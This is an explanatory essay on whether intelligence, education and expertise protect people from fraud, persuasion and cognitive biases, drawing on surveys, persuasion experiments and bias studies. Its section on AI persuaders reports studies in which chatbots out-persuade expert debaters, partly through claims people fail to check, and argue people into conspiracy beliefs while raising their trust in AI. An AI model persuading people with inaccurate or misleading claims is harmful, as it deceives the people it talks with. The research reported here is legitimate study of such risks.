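# Whether intelligence and expertise protect people from deception and manipulation

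## What counts as being protected from deception?

Psychologists, criminologists and fraud investigators have long asked whether intelligent, educated or expert people are harder to deceive. Common sense suggests they are, but there are well-known stories of clever people who lost their savings or vouched for a psychic. The answer matters for efforts to reduce fraud or false belief through education. Developers of artificial intelligence now ask whether more capable models are also harder to trick.

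Troy Hunt is a security researcher who runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their data has leaked. In March 2025 he typed his password and one-time code into a fake login page for the mailing service Mailchimp, and the attackers' software almost immediately exported his newsletter list of about 16,000 records.

In *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List*, Hunt describes falling for a phishing message despite being well qualified to spot one. He does a regular radio segment on scams, and he had spent part of the previous day with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre discussing logins that resist this kind of attack. He also says that he had caught a huge number of similar messages early, and that this one reached him when he was badly jet-lagged. If only one fake message in several thousand gets past him, he is very well protected, even though he was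 fooled this time.

So the case is weak evidence about whether expertise protects people. To find out, one needs to know how many experts were deceived, how many were not, and the same two numbers for people without the expertise. A famous victim adds one to the first number and gives no information about the other three. Lists of famous victims, which often include the clients of the financier Bernard Madoff, are also skewed, because journalists pick people who ought to have known better. Most victims never appear on any list. Kieffer and Mottola (2016), in *Understanding and Combating Investment Fraud*, note that many keep quiet out of embarrassment or because they think reporting is pointless.

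People also misjudge how common fraud is. According to the FINRA Foundation's *Confident You Can Detect Financial Fraud* (2026), a survey report from the educational arm of the US brokerage industry's regulator, people guessed on average that 46 percent of American adults lose money to fraud each year. The foundation measured 14 percent.

### Which trait, and which kind of deception

"Clever" can refer to several traits that researchers measure separately. Cognitive ability, or intelligence, is performance on tests of reasoning, vocabulary, memory and similar skills. Analytic thinking is the tendency to check a first intuition by reasoning. Psychologists often measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball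 costs ten cents, but it costs five. Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking, and it can be high in people without much cognitive ability.

Education is the schooling a person has completed, though surveys usually record only whether they hold a degree. Domain expertise is trained knowledge and skill in one field, such as medicine, finance or computer security, so a surgeon with two decades of education may not know how a bond works.

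Few studies measure all of these. Fraud surveys in particular tend to record education and the score on a quiz of three to five questions about topics like interest rates, inflation and diversification. That score, called "financial literacy", is closer to a measure of narrow domain knowledge than of intelligence. A result about graduates, or about people who understand compound interest, therefore doesn't automatically apply to people with high intelligence test scores.

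Deceptions also differ. A liar asserts what he believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. Fraud is deception for gain, usually money. Titus and Gover, in *Personal Fraud*, define fraud against individuals as deliberate deception with a promise of goods, services or financial benefits that do not exist, that the seller never meant to provide, or that he grossly misrepresented. Such fraud can be hard to tell from an ordinary bad purchase. In the survey they discuss, the frauds that people most often reported as successful included appliance and car repairs, and they concede that some of these might have been misunderstandings or bad shopping experiences. To exclude such cases, Basaran Sahin, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns in Fraud Awareness*, told respondents that a late delivery or a disappointing product did not count.

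Manipulation uses a person's fears, wishes or loyalties to get around their judgement, and it can do so without any false statements. Kieffer and Mottola describe tactics common in investment scams: false urgency, borrowed authority, the claim that everyone else is buying, and a free meal that creates a sense of debt. They note that ordinary marketers use the same techniques every day. The message Hunt received combined manipulation with a lie, falsely suggesting that he would be unable to send his newsletter. He thought it cleverly used just enough urgency to get him to act.

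Honest persuasion is the attempt to change someone's mind with reasons and evidence that the speaker believes are sound. Changing one's mind in response is not a failure, although persuasion experiments can make the participants who change their minds least look the strongest. Someone whom no argument could persuade would be safe from swindlers but would also reject good advice from a doctor.

### Exposure and susceptibility

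Exposure is how often deceptive attempts reach a person. Susceptibility is the chance that the person falls for an attempt that has reached them. The number of successful deceptions per head is one multiplied by the other:

successes per head = attempts per head × chance that each attempt succeeds

Suppose scammers approach each ordinary investor once a year and succeed one time in ten. A thousand of these investors would suffer 100 frauds a year. Suppose scammers approach each expert five times a year, because experts have more money and take more calls, and succeed one time in twenty. A thousand experts would suffer 250 frauds a year (5 × 0.05 × 1,000), affecting about 226 different people if the attempts are independent. Anyone who looked only at the victims would conclude that expertise makes people gullible, even though each attempt is half as likely to fool an expert.

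Kieffer and Mottola analysed survey answers from about 1,700 Americans aged 40 and over, a tenth of whom had lost significant money in an investment that was probably fraudulent. After adjusting only for demographics such as age, sex and income, college graduates had 1.42 times the odds of being victims that other people had. But graduates had also received fraudulent offers at 1.33 times the rate of other people. Adjusting for financial literacy, attitudes to risk and debt, and the appeal of typical scam claims reduced the odds ratio from 1.42 to about 1.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference. Adjusting also for the number of different scam offers each person had received reduced it to 1.00.

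The traits that raise exposure may differ from those that raise susceptibility. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Examining older adults’ vulnerability to online health scams*, surveyed 471 retired people in China and modelled exposure and susceptibility separately. People who used apps and social networks heavily, had risky online habits or were chronically ill tended to see more scams. Once people had seen a scam, a lack of skill with digital protections made them likelier to lose money, while help from younger relatives reduced the losses.

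Surveys have trouble measuring exposure, though, because people can only report the attempts they noticed. In the survey by Basaran Sahin and colleagues, respondents who could name identity theft or impersonation as types of fraud were more likely to say that a fraudster had targeted them. The researchers think these people were probably better at spotting attempts, not targeted more often.

Surveys that count only the scam attempts people remember can badly distort the comparison. Suppose two people each receive ten scam messages and fall for one, so they are equally susceptible. The more knowledgeable person notices all ten and reports one loss in ten attempts. The other deletes eight without a thought, remembers two, and reports one loss in two. The survey would make the knowledgeable person look five times safer. Experiments avoid this problem by sending everyone the same messages, but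 those messages are less tempting than real scams.

### Telling true from false, and merely doubting more

A person who falls for fewer deceptions than someone with equal exposure may be better at telling true from false, or may simply believe less of everything. Researchers separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* gives the standard definitions for news. Discrimination is the ability to tell real items from fake ones, and response bias is a tendency to call items real, or to call them fake, regardless of whether they are.

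The theory pictures each headline as producing some feeling of plausibility in the reader. True headlines produce more of it on average than false ones, but the two spread out into overlapping bell curves. The reader believes whatever falls above some threshold. Let H be the share of true headlines that the reader believes and F the share of false headlines that the reader believes. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. Then:

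d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The distance between the two bell curves, d' ("d-prime"), measures discrimination. It is zero for a reader who believes true and false headlines equally often. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves is called c. A negative c means a leaning towards "true", and a positive c means a leaning towards "false" (*Misinformation effects in an online sample*).

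A trusting reader might believe 80 percent of true headlines and 40 percent of false ones, while a wary reader might believe 60 percent and 20 percent.

| | True headlines believed (H) | False headlines believed (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 80% | 40% | 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Wary reader | 60% | 20% | 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09 | +0.29 |

Suppose a wary reader believes 20 percent of false headlines and a trusting reader believes 40 percent. Counting only falsehoods believed, the wary reader looks twice as well protected. But the wary reader also rejects 40 percent of true headlines, while the trusting reader rejects 20 percent. The two are equally good at telling true from false (d', a measure of that ability, is about 1.1 for both). The wary reader just needs more convincing before believing any headline. Which reader judges more headlines correctly depends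 on how many are false. If half are false, each gets 70 percent right. If only one in ten is false, the trusting reader gets 78 percent right and the wary reader 62 percent.

In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants correctly rejected 79.2 percent of false news items but recognised only 47.2 percent of the true ones. Much of their success came from general scepticism, though the figures are rough because the test contained only two false items. Bad News, an online game meant to teach players the tricks used in fake news, is a more worrying example because people have treated it as training. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports a reanalysis of the available experiments in which, with two exceptions, the game made players more inclined to call news false but no better at telling which news was false.

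Fraud surveys can't separate the ability to spot deception from general distrust. They count the bad offers people accepted but not the good ones they turned down, so someone who hangs up on every caller, including their bank, gets a perfect score.

### Four possible answers

There are four candidate answers, and they predict different things once exposure and general caution are out of the way.

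**General protection.** Most deceptions have a flaw, and people who reason well should find more of these flaws on any topic. If this is right, people with higher cognitive ability, or a stronger habit of analytic thinking, should be better at telling deceptive messages from honest ones (a higher d') on many unrelated topics. They should also fall victim less often when exposed to the same attempts. Evidence from one topic is not enough, because it would also fit the narrower answer that protection is limited to particular topics.

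On one view, expertise protects people only inside their own field, where they know what the genuine article looks like. An auditor knows how honest accounts normally read but has no comparable knowledge of séances. If this view is right, experts should have an advantage inside their field that fades outside it, and a study of scams in general has found a hint of the same pattern. For *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Education made little or no difference to who lost money, but 9 percent of those who had already heard of the particular scam lost money, against 34 percent of those who had not. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because the respondents had chosen to file a report and were recalling afterwards what they had known before.

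Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) found a related result in a far larger American survey of 21,980 people. People who scored higher on a test of financial knowledge reported being targeted by fraudsters more, but among those targeted, they had fewer losses. How much people thought they knew predicted neither. The fewer losses look like protection, although some of the difference could come from knowledgeable people noticing more of the attempts that failed.

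**No effect.** Deception may work mostly through things that intelligence doesn't touch, such as tiredness, loneliness, haste, or the habit of taking people at their word. If so, susceptibility should stay the same as ability or education rises. Titus and Gover report a national telephone survey of 1,246 American adults in which 31 percent had met at least one fraud attempt in the past year and 48 percent of the attempts succeeded. No demographic variable predicted whether an attempt would succeed. But fewer than 400 people had received an attempt, so the survey could have missed a real difference. If those people were split evenly by education, a gap of nearly ten percentage points could go unnoticed.

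Intelligence and expertise could make people more vulnerable to deception. A clever person can build a better case for what they already want to believe, and an expert may be confident enough to skip a check that a nervous beginner would make. To show this, a study would have to find that more able people lose more often per attempt, which is a much stronger claim than that more of them are victims. The closest evidence comes from Kieffer and Mottola, who found that each extra correct answer on a financial quiz multiplied the odds of being an investment fraud victim by 1.19, even after controlling for the number of scam offers each person received.

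They suggest overconfidence as the reason but admit that nobody had shown it was. I see two more ordinary explanations that their data can't exclude. They counted how many of nine kinds of offer had ever reached a person but not how often each kind had, so financially literate people may have heard more pitches than the count shows. Some people may also have learned about finance because they had already lost money to a swindler.

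## Are more intelligent people harder to persuade?

William McGuire, an American social psychologist, argued in the 1960s that intelligence can make people either harder or easier to persuade. A message changes someone's mind only if they take it in, by paying attention and understanding it, and then accept it. McGuire called these steps reception and yielding. Intelligent people should be better at reception because they follow arguments more easily, but they should yield less often because they notice flaws and think of objections. Chaiken (1980) observed that much earlier persuasion research had assumed that speakers, messages and audiences affect opinions through one of these two steps.

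The chance that a message influences someone is the product of the two:

influence = chance of reception × chance of yielding

The table below applies this formula to three messages, using invented numbers. At each level of ability, the chance of yielding is the same for all three messages, and only reception changes.

| Ability | Ordinary message | Message everyone understands | Difficult message |
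|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| Middle | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| High | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |

Ordinary messages have the most influence on people of middle ability, because people of low ability often don't understand messages they would usually accept, and people of high ability understand them but usually reject them.

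If everyone understands a message, its influence depends only on how readily people yield to it, and that influence falls steadily as intelligence rises. A phone call claiming that the bank has frozen your account is simple enough for almost everyone to understand, so more intelligent people should be less likely to fall for it.

The difficult message influences the most able people most. They still reject it four times out of five, but hardly anyone of low ability understands it well enough to accept it. An investment pitch that relies on option pricing might work this way. With these numbers, people of high ability yield a quarter as often as people of low ability, so any message they are more than four times as likely to take in will influence them more.

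The model is hard to refute by looking at influence alone, because it is compatible with influence that rises with intelligence, falls with it, or peaks in the middle. To test it, researchers have to measure reception separately, for example by asking people afterwards what the message said.

The main review of the early experiments is *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (1992), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by the psychologists Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood. They found that less intelligent people were easier to influence, and that people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem. Rhodes and Wood explained the self-esteem result with McGuire's two steps, saying that people with low self-esteem had trouble taking in the message and people with high self-esteem tended not to yield.

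The result for intelligence is the best direct evidence that ability protects people from persuasion in general. It matches the column for a message everyone understands, which suggests that most of the messages in these experiments were fairly easy. If so, the result may not carry over to a complicated financial pitch. Rhodes and Wood also combined persuasion with conformity, which is going along with what other people say and need not involve any argument. The typical laboratory experiment of the period measured opinions soon after a short message from a stranger, whereas a swindler may work on a victim for months.

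A bigger problem is that "easier to influence" doesn't distinguish accepting bad arguments from accepting good ones.

### Strong arguments and weak ones

In the table, people of a given ability are equally likely to yield to any message they understand. But a sensible person should yield more often to a good argument than to a bad one. The American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo took this into account in the 1980s when they developed the elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about a message's arguments and comparing them with what one already knows.

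People elaborate on a message, meaning they think carefully about its arguments, when they are both motivated and able to. Their opinion then depends mostly on how good the arguments seem to them. Petty and Cacioppo called this the central route to persuasion. When people lack either motivation or ability, they rely more on cues that take little thought, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments. This is the peripheral route.

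In an experiment published with Rachel Goldman in 1981, Petty and Cacioppo told students about a proposal to require a comprehensive exam for graduation. Some students heard that the rule might start the next year, and others that it might start in ten years, long after they had left. The quality of the arguments mattered most for the students who might have to take the exam. For the other students, it mattered more whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high-school class.

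Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, has a similar effect to having a personal stake. In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris reported that students with a high need for cognition distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments than other students did. People who like thinking therefore tend to be more persuaded than others by strong arguments and less persuaded by weak ones, rather than being harder to persuade overall.

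Average persuasion is a poor measure of protection. Suppose a strong argument moves a keen thinker by 12 points on a 100-point scale and a weak argument doesn't move them at all, while either argument moves a reluctant thinker by 6 points. If half the arguments are strong, both people move by 6 points on average. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that they were equally persuadable, though only the keen thinker can tell good arguments from bad.

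Careful thinking can also go wrong when someone who wants to keep a belief looks only for faults in the evidence against it, which psychologists call biased elaboration. A strong argument may then fail because the listener is clever enough to invent a reply. Political knowledge could have a similar effect. Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) cite the political scientist John Zaller's view that people reject arguments that conflict with their outlook only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Someone who knows little about politics might therefore accept a good argument against their own side that a better-informed supporter would dismiss.

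The classic evidence for biased elaboration is an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and both said their views had become stronger.

Alexander Coppock, a political scientist at Yale, thinks psychologists have made too much of results like this. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue. Just talk data* reports that he thinks the evidence for people reasoning against unwelcome information rests on weak research designs. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock argues from randomised experiments that nearly everyone's views shift at least a little towards the information they receive, and rarely if ever away from it. If he is right, biased elaboration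 may still reduce the effect of a good argument, but it very rarely reverses it.

### Do educated and knowledgeable people move less?

Coppock (2016) looked across 20 experiments for any group whose views had moved away from the evidence. He found none, whether he defined groups by prior attitudes, standard demographics (which normally include education) or combinations of these. This shows that different groups move in the same direction, though possibly by different amounts.

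Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared 27 survey experiments with replications of them, covering 101,745 responses. With some exceptions, the effects were about the same size across subgroups. This makes it unlikely that graduates are generally immune to messages that sway everyone else. It doesn't show whether they are better at separating strong arguments from weak ones, because the keen and reluctant thinkers in the example above would also be persuaded by the same amount on average.

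Coppock compares the way people update their opinions to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. On this view, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of the old opinion and the new information. People who know more about a topic should therefore be harder to persuade, even if they find no flaw in what they hear, because their old opinion gets more weight.

Suppose a novice and an expert both rate a policy at 20 out of 100, the novice based on 4 pieces of evidence and the expert on 36. Both then hear 4 equally good pieces of evidence that support a rating of 80. The novice moves 30 points, to (4 × 20 + 4 × 80) / 8 = 50, and the expert moves 6 points, to (36 × 20 + 4 × 80) / 40 = 26, although neither has questioned the new evidence.

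This kind of resistance protects experts from a liar's invented facts, but it also makes them slower to accept true ones. It should apply only to topics they already have a lot of evidence about, which supports the view that expertise protects people mainly inside their own field.

### AI persuaders

More recently, researchers have studied persuasion using chatbots, which can argue with thousands of people and answer each person's objections. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a chatbot's influence did not vary significantly with people's interest in politics, how widely they followed the news, how familiar they were with such systems, how much they trusted them or how neutral they thought them, after correction for the number of tests. People with more interest in politics seemed easier to persuade under one set of conditions and harder under another, which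 looks like chance. Interest in politics is a rough stand-in for political knowledge, though, and neither measures intelligence.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them.

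The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters did the arguing, so these results don't show that debaters are easy to persuade. The audience is more relevant here, and the researchers checked how much its members already knew about each issue.

The AI systems' lead over all the human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more, which is about a quarter smaller. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't measure how much knowledge reduced persuasion overall.

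The AI systems seem to have won mainly by making more claims. They wrote 294 words per message against the debaters' 54, and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This result fits McGuire's account of yielding, because a long, immediate reply gives the reader less opportunity to think of objections. It also fits the peripheral route, since people may take many arguments as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

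According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions that people adopt without much thought should fade quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded. The AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. But the AI systems kept at least as large a share of their effect as the humans did, so there is no sign that their persuasion was shallower.

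The participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The participants could not look anything up inside the chat. The result also describes them as a whole, so some may have done better.

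Changing someone's opinion is also easier than getting them to act, and a fraudster needs them to act. An earlier study by members of the same team, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), reports that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. People who felt they had learned a lot tended to change their opinions, but they were no more likely to sign. Someone who judges information well may therefore still be open to pressure that doesn't depend on information.

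### Changing one's mind for good reasons

Conspiracy theories are a useful test of whether good evidence can correct false beliefs, because many researchers had thought that believers were almost impossible to persuade with evidence.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory they held and their evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Other believers discussed an unrelated topic with it. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

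*Science*, which published the study, issued a formal warning about it after the researchers reported that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. The reduction is still about 20 percent and lasts two months.

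Follow-up studies make it less likely that people were simply deferring to a machine. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the conversations worked whether participants thought they were talking to a human or an AI. *Just the facts* describes another experiment, which tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted through most of the changes. The believers seem to have responded to the content of the model's messages, as people on the central route should.

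But being open to evidence is useful only if the evidence is mostly true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue either for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Belief moved substantially in whichever direction the model argued. Debunking produced more of the very large changes of mind, and a later correction undid the effect of the misleading conversations. But people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative than people who heard the case against it, and they came away with more trust in AI.

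## Do intelligence and training remove biases?

A message can also mislead people without making an argument, by exploiting a cognitive bias, which is a tendency to make mistakes in a predictable direction. Unlike random mistakes, these don't cancel out across many people.

Anchoring is a standard example. In a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65, although everyone had reason to think the number was random.

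Researchers can measure the effect with an anchoring index:

anchoring index = difference between the estimates / difference between the anchors

The anchoring index here is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 36 percent. An index of zero means people ignored the anchor, and 100 percent means their estimates shifted as much as the anchor did. A salesman can use an anchor without lying by mentioning a very high price before offering a "discount."

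### Which biases shrink with ability

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, reported seven studies in which many classic biases were uncorrelated with scores on tests of cognitive ability. In a further experiment, some biases were smaller in people with higher ability. The table gives examples of both.

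| Bias | What people do | Smaller in abler people? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Let an irrelevant number pull their estimate | No |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same facts are worded differently | No |
| Conjunction effect | Think "a bank teller and a feminist" likelier than "a bank teller" | No |
| Sunk-cost effect | Continue with a bad plan because they have already paid for it | No |
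| Belief bias | Accept a faulty argument because they believe its conclusion | Yes |
| Denominator neglect | Prefer 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |

Where intelligence does help, it correlates with correct answers at about 0.20 to 0.45. With a correlation of 0.3, someone one standard deviation above average in intelligence tends to score 0.3 standard deviations above average on the bias test.

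Stanovich and West's explanation is that ability helps when something warns people that their first reaction may be wrong. Tests of belief bias usually include such a warning. They tell people to assume, for example, that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, and then ask whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. It does follow, and more able people are better at setting aside what they know about cigarettes. The anchoring experiment had a between-subjects design, meaning each person saw only one number, so nothing drew attention to its influence, and people being swindled get no warning either.

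The 2008 results came from university students, though, and later work with other samples found a closer link between intelligence and resisting bias. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people with a wide range of ability on logic problems, the conjunction effect and the neglect of base rates (how common something is to begin with). After correcting for measurement error, they found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and an underlying skill at these tests. *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life*, a study of financial expectations in Britain, cites evidence that intelligence reduces overconfidence, framing effects, the sunk-cost effect and hindsight bias (the feeling of having known the outcome all along).

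The psychologist Timothy Bates argues that irrationality is largely the same thing as low intelligence. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports his analysis of 1,570 twins. A single general ability explained their scores on both ordinary ability tests and the Cognitive Reflection Test, and adding a separate factor for rationality didn't improve the fit. But the Cognitive Reflection Test doesn't measure whether people change their minds when someone rewords a question.

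More capable people can also make errors that are smaller but easier to predict. In *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (2023), participants had to combine base rates with other evidence. High scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test made smaller errors, but these leaned in one direction, averaging −11.9. Low scorers' errors were larger but mostly cancelled out, averaging −0.66. A manipulator would therefore find high scorers' errors easier to plan around.

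### The bias blind spot

People see biases in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether more cognitively able people have a smaller blind spot. Students read descriptions of biases, then rated how prone they and the average student at their university were to each bias.

If anything, the blind spot was larger in people with higher ability. In the larger of two studies, it had small positive correlations, from about 0.10 to 0.26, with all four measures: the SAT (a university admissions test), the Cognitive Reflection Test, need for cognition, and actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own views). In the smaller study, the correlation with the Cognitive Reflection Test was again about 0.10 but not statistically significant.

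The paper doesn't support the conclusion that intelligent people are more biased, which some readers drew after a popular magazine article presented its finding as evidence that intelligence makes things worse. It notes that most biases correlate negatively with cognitive ability and that the blind spot is an exception. Earlier research had found the biases used in the study to be unrelated to ability. The paper suggests that able students were used to doing better than others on mental tasks and wrongly expected the same on these.

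It is hard to tell whether the blind spot is a mistake for any one person. Most people can't be less biased than average, but a particular person who claims to be may be right. Mandel, Collins and colleagues investigated this in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), which reports two experiments with 1,057 Canadians and Americans. They used ability tests, whereas earlier studies had relied on self-reported SAT scores. In both experiments, people with higher ability tended to have a larger blind spot (a correlation of 0.20).

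The second experiment also measured the biases themselves. Anchoring, outcome bias (judging a decision by how it happened to turn out) and belief bias were all smaller in more able people. The conjunction effect was not, and neither were two social biases (taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances, and letting one good quality influence one's view of a whole person). More able people therefore had some grounds for thinking themselves less biased, but their confidence didn't correspond to their performance. Being less prone to a particular bias didn't explain why they had a larger blind spot for it.

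Mandel and colleagues think much of the blind spot may come from how researchers ask the question. Participants read that people in general show a bias, and then rate the average person. It is reasonable for them to agree with what they have just read, but they learn nothing about themselves from it. In the first experiment, 74 percent of participants gave other people an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, while 50 percent did so for themselves.

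The link between the blind spot and ability may also depend on which biases are studied or how ability is measured. An earlier study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found no correlation between the blind spot and verbal SAT scores, and a small negative correlation with maths scores. None of these experiments tested whether people with a large blind spot are easier to deceive. They may be, since people who think only others fall for tricks may not bother to check, but this is a guess.

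### Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to look for and evaluate evidence in ways that favour one's own side. Propagandists and swindlers can exploit it by telling people what they already want to believe.

In one of Stanovich and West's experiments, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash. About 78 percent said the United States should ban it. When other students read that the car was a Ford Explorer and that Germany was considering a ban, only 51 percent supported the ban. Students above the median in cognitive ability were just as biased as those below it.

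Other experiments gave similar results. When David Perkins and colleagues asked people to list arguments on an issue, more intelligent people listed more arguments, but intelligence was much less related to how many they listed against their own position. Stanovich and West also looked at 15 issues on which people's beliefs suited their circumstances or loyalties. For example, smokers were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was no smaller among the more able students on any of the issues.

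Most of these participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, and a narrow range makes correlations look weaker. If the correlation were 0.3 in the whole population and ability varied two thirds as much among students, the correlation among students would be about 0.2. The narrow range could therefore hide a weak correlation, but it is unlikely to reduce a substantial one to the zero that several of these studies found.

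Intelligence may give some protection even if it has no correlation with myside bias. Paul Klaczynski and colleagues asked people to criticise flawed experiments, some supporting their opinions and some contradicting them. People with higher verbal ability reasoned better about both kinds, but were just as inclined as everyone else to treat the unwelcome experiments more harshly. An able person may therefore be harder to fool with a flattering falsehood than a less able person, but still more likely to believe it than an unflattering one.

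### Motivated numeracy

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues reported a more worrying result. They gave 1,111 Americans a test of numeracy, which is skill with numbers, and then a table of results from an invented study. One version was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

In one experiment, people judged from a table of results whether a skin cream worked. The cream looked effective to anyone who considered only the largest number, the 223 users who got better. But those were 75 percent of the 298 users, while 84 percent of the people who didn't use the cream got better (107 out of 128). More numerate people were better at noticing this.

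Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results about crime in cities with and without bans on carrying concealed handguns. Numeracy now helped people much more when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. The most numerate Democrats and Republicans therefore disagreed more about the data than the least numerate ones. Kahan called this motivated numeracy, and argued that people use their skill with numbers selectively to protect the beliefs of their political group. If he is right, teaching statistics could make political disagreements worse.

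Later studies have mostly failed to find that numeracy widens the gap. Connor, Sullivan, Alfano and Tintarev (2020) gave western Europeans a similar problem about immigration. People were worse at interpreting data that went against their views, but the gap was no larger among the more numerate. Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication in Sweden, committing to their analysis in advance, and their results also did not support Kahan's. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of Americans.

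There is much better evidence that people handle unwelcome numbers badly than that numerate people do so more than others. People who handle them badly aren't necessarily defending their side. Someone who expects gun bans to reduce crime won't be surprised by a table that seems to show this, and may not check the arithmetic. Either way, numeracy doesn't seem to make people less politically biased, which fits the results on myside bias.

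### Experts in their own fields

Several experiments found that professionals didn't resist biases when doing familiar work, which is evidence against the view that expertise protects people inside their own field.

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) asked German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter in a hypothetical case. Each first rolled a pair of dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, and said whether the sentence should be more or less than that number of months. Those who rolled 3 gave an average sentence of about 5 months, and those who rolled 9 gave about 8. Neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect across the researchers' experiments, although each experiment involved only a few dozen people.

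Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents value a house in Tucson, Arizona, after touring it and reading an information pack in which the researchers had varied the asking price. The agents' anchoring index was 41 percent, against 48 percent for business students with no experience of property. The students admitted that the asking price had affected them, but the agents denied it. Asking prices normally carry some information about a house, so it is more sensible to give weight to them than to dice.

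Doctors were no less vulnerable to framing than patients in a study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982). Participants chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of the doctors told that 90 percent of patients survive the first month after surgery, 84 percent chose surgery. Of those told that 10 percent die in the first month, only 50 percent did.

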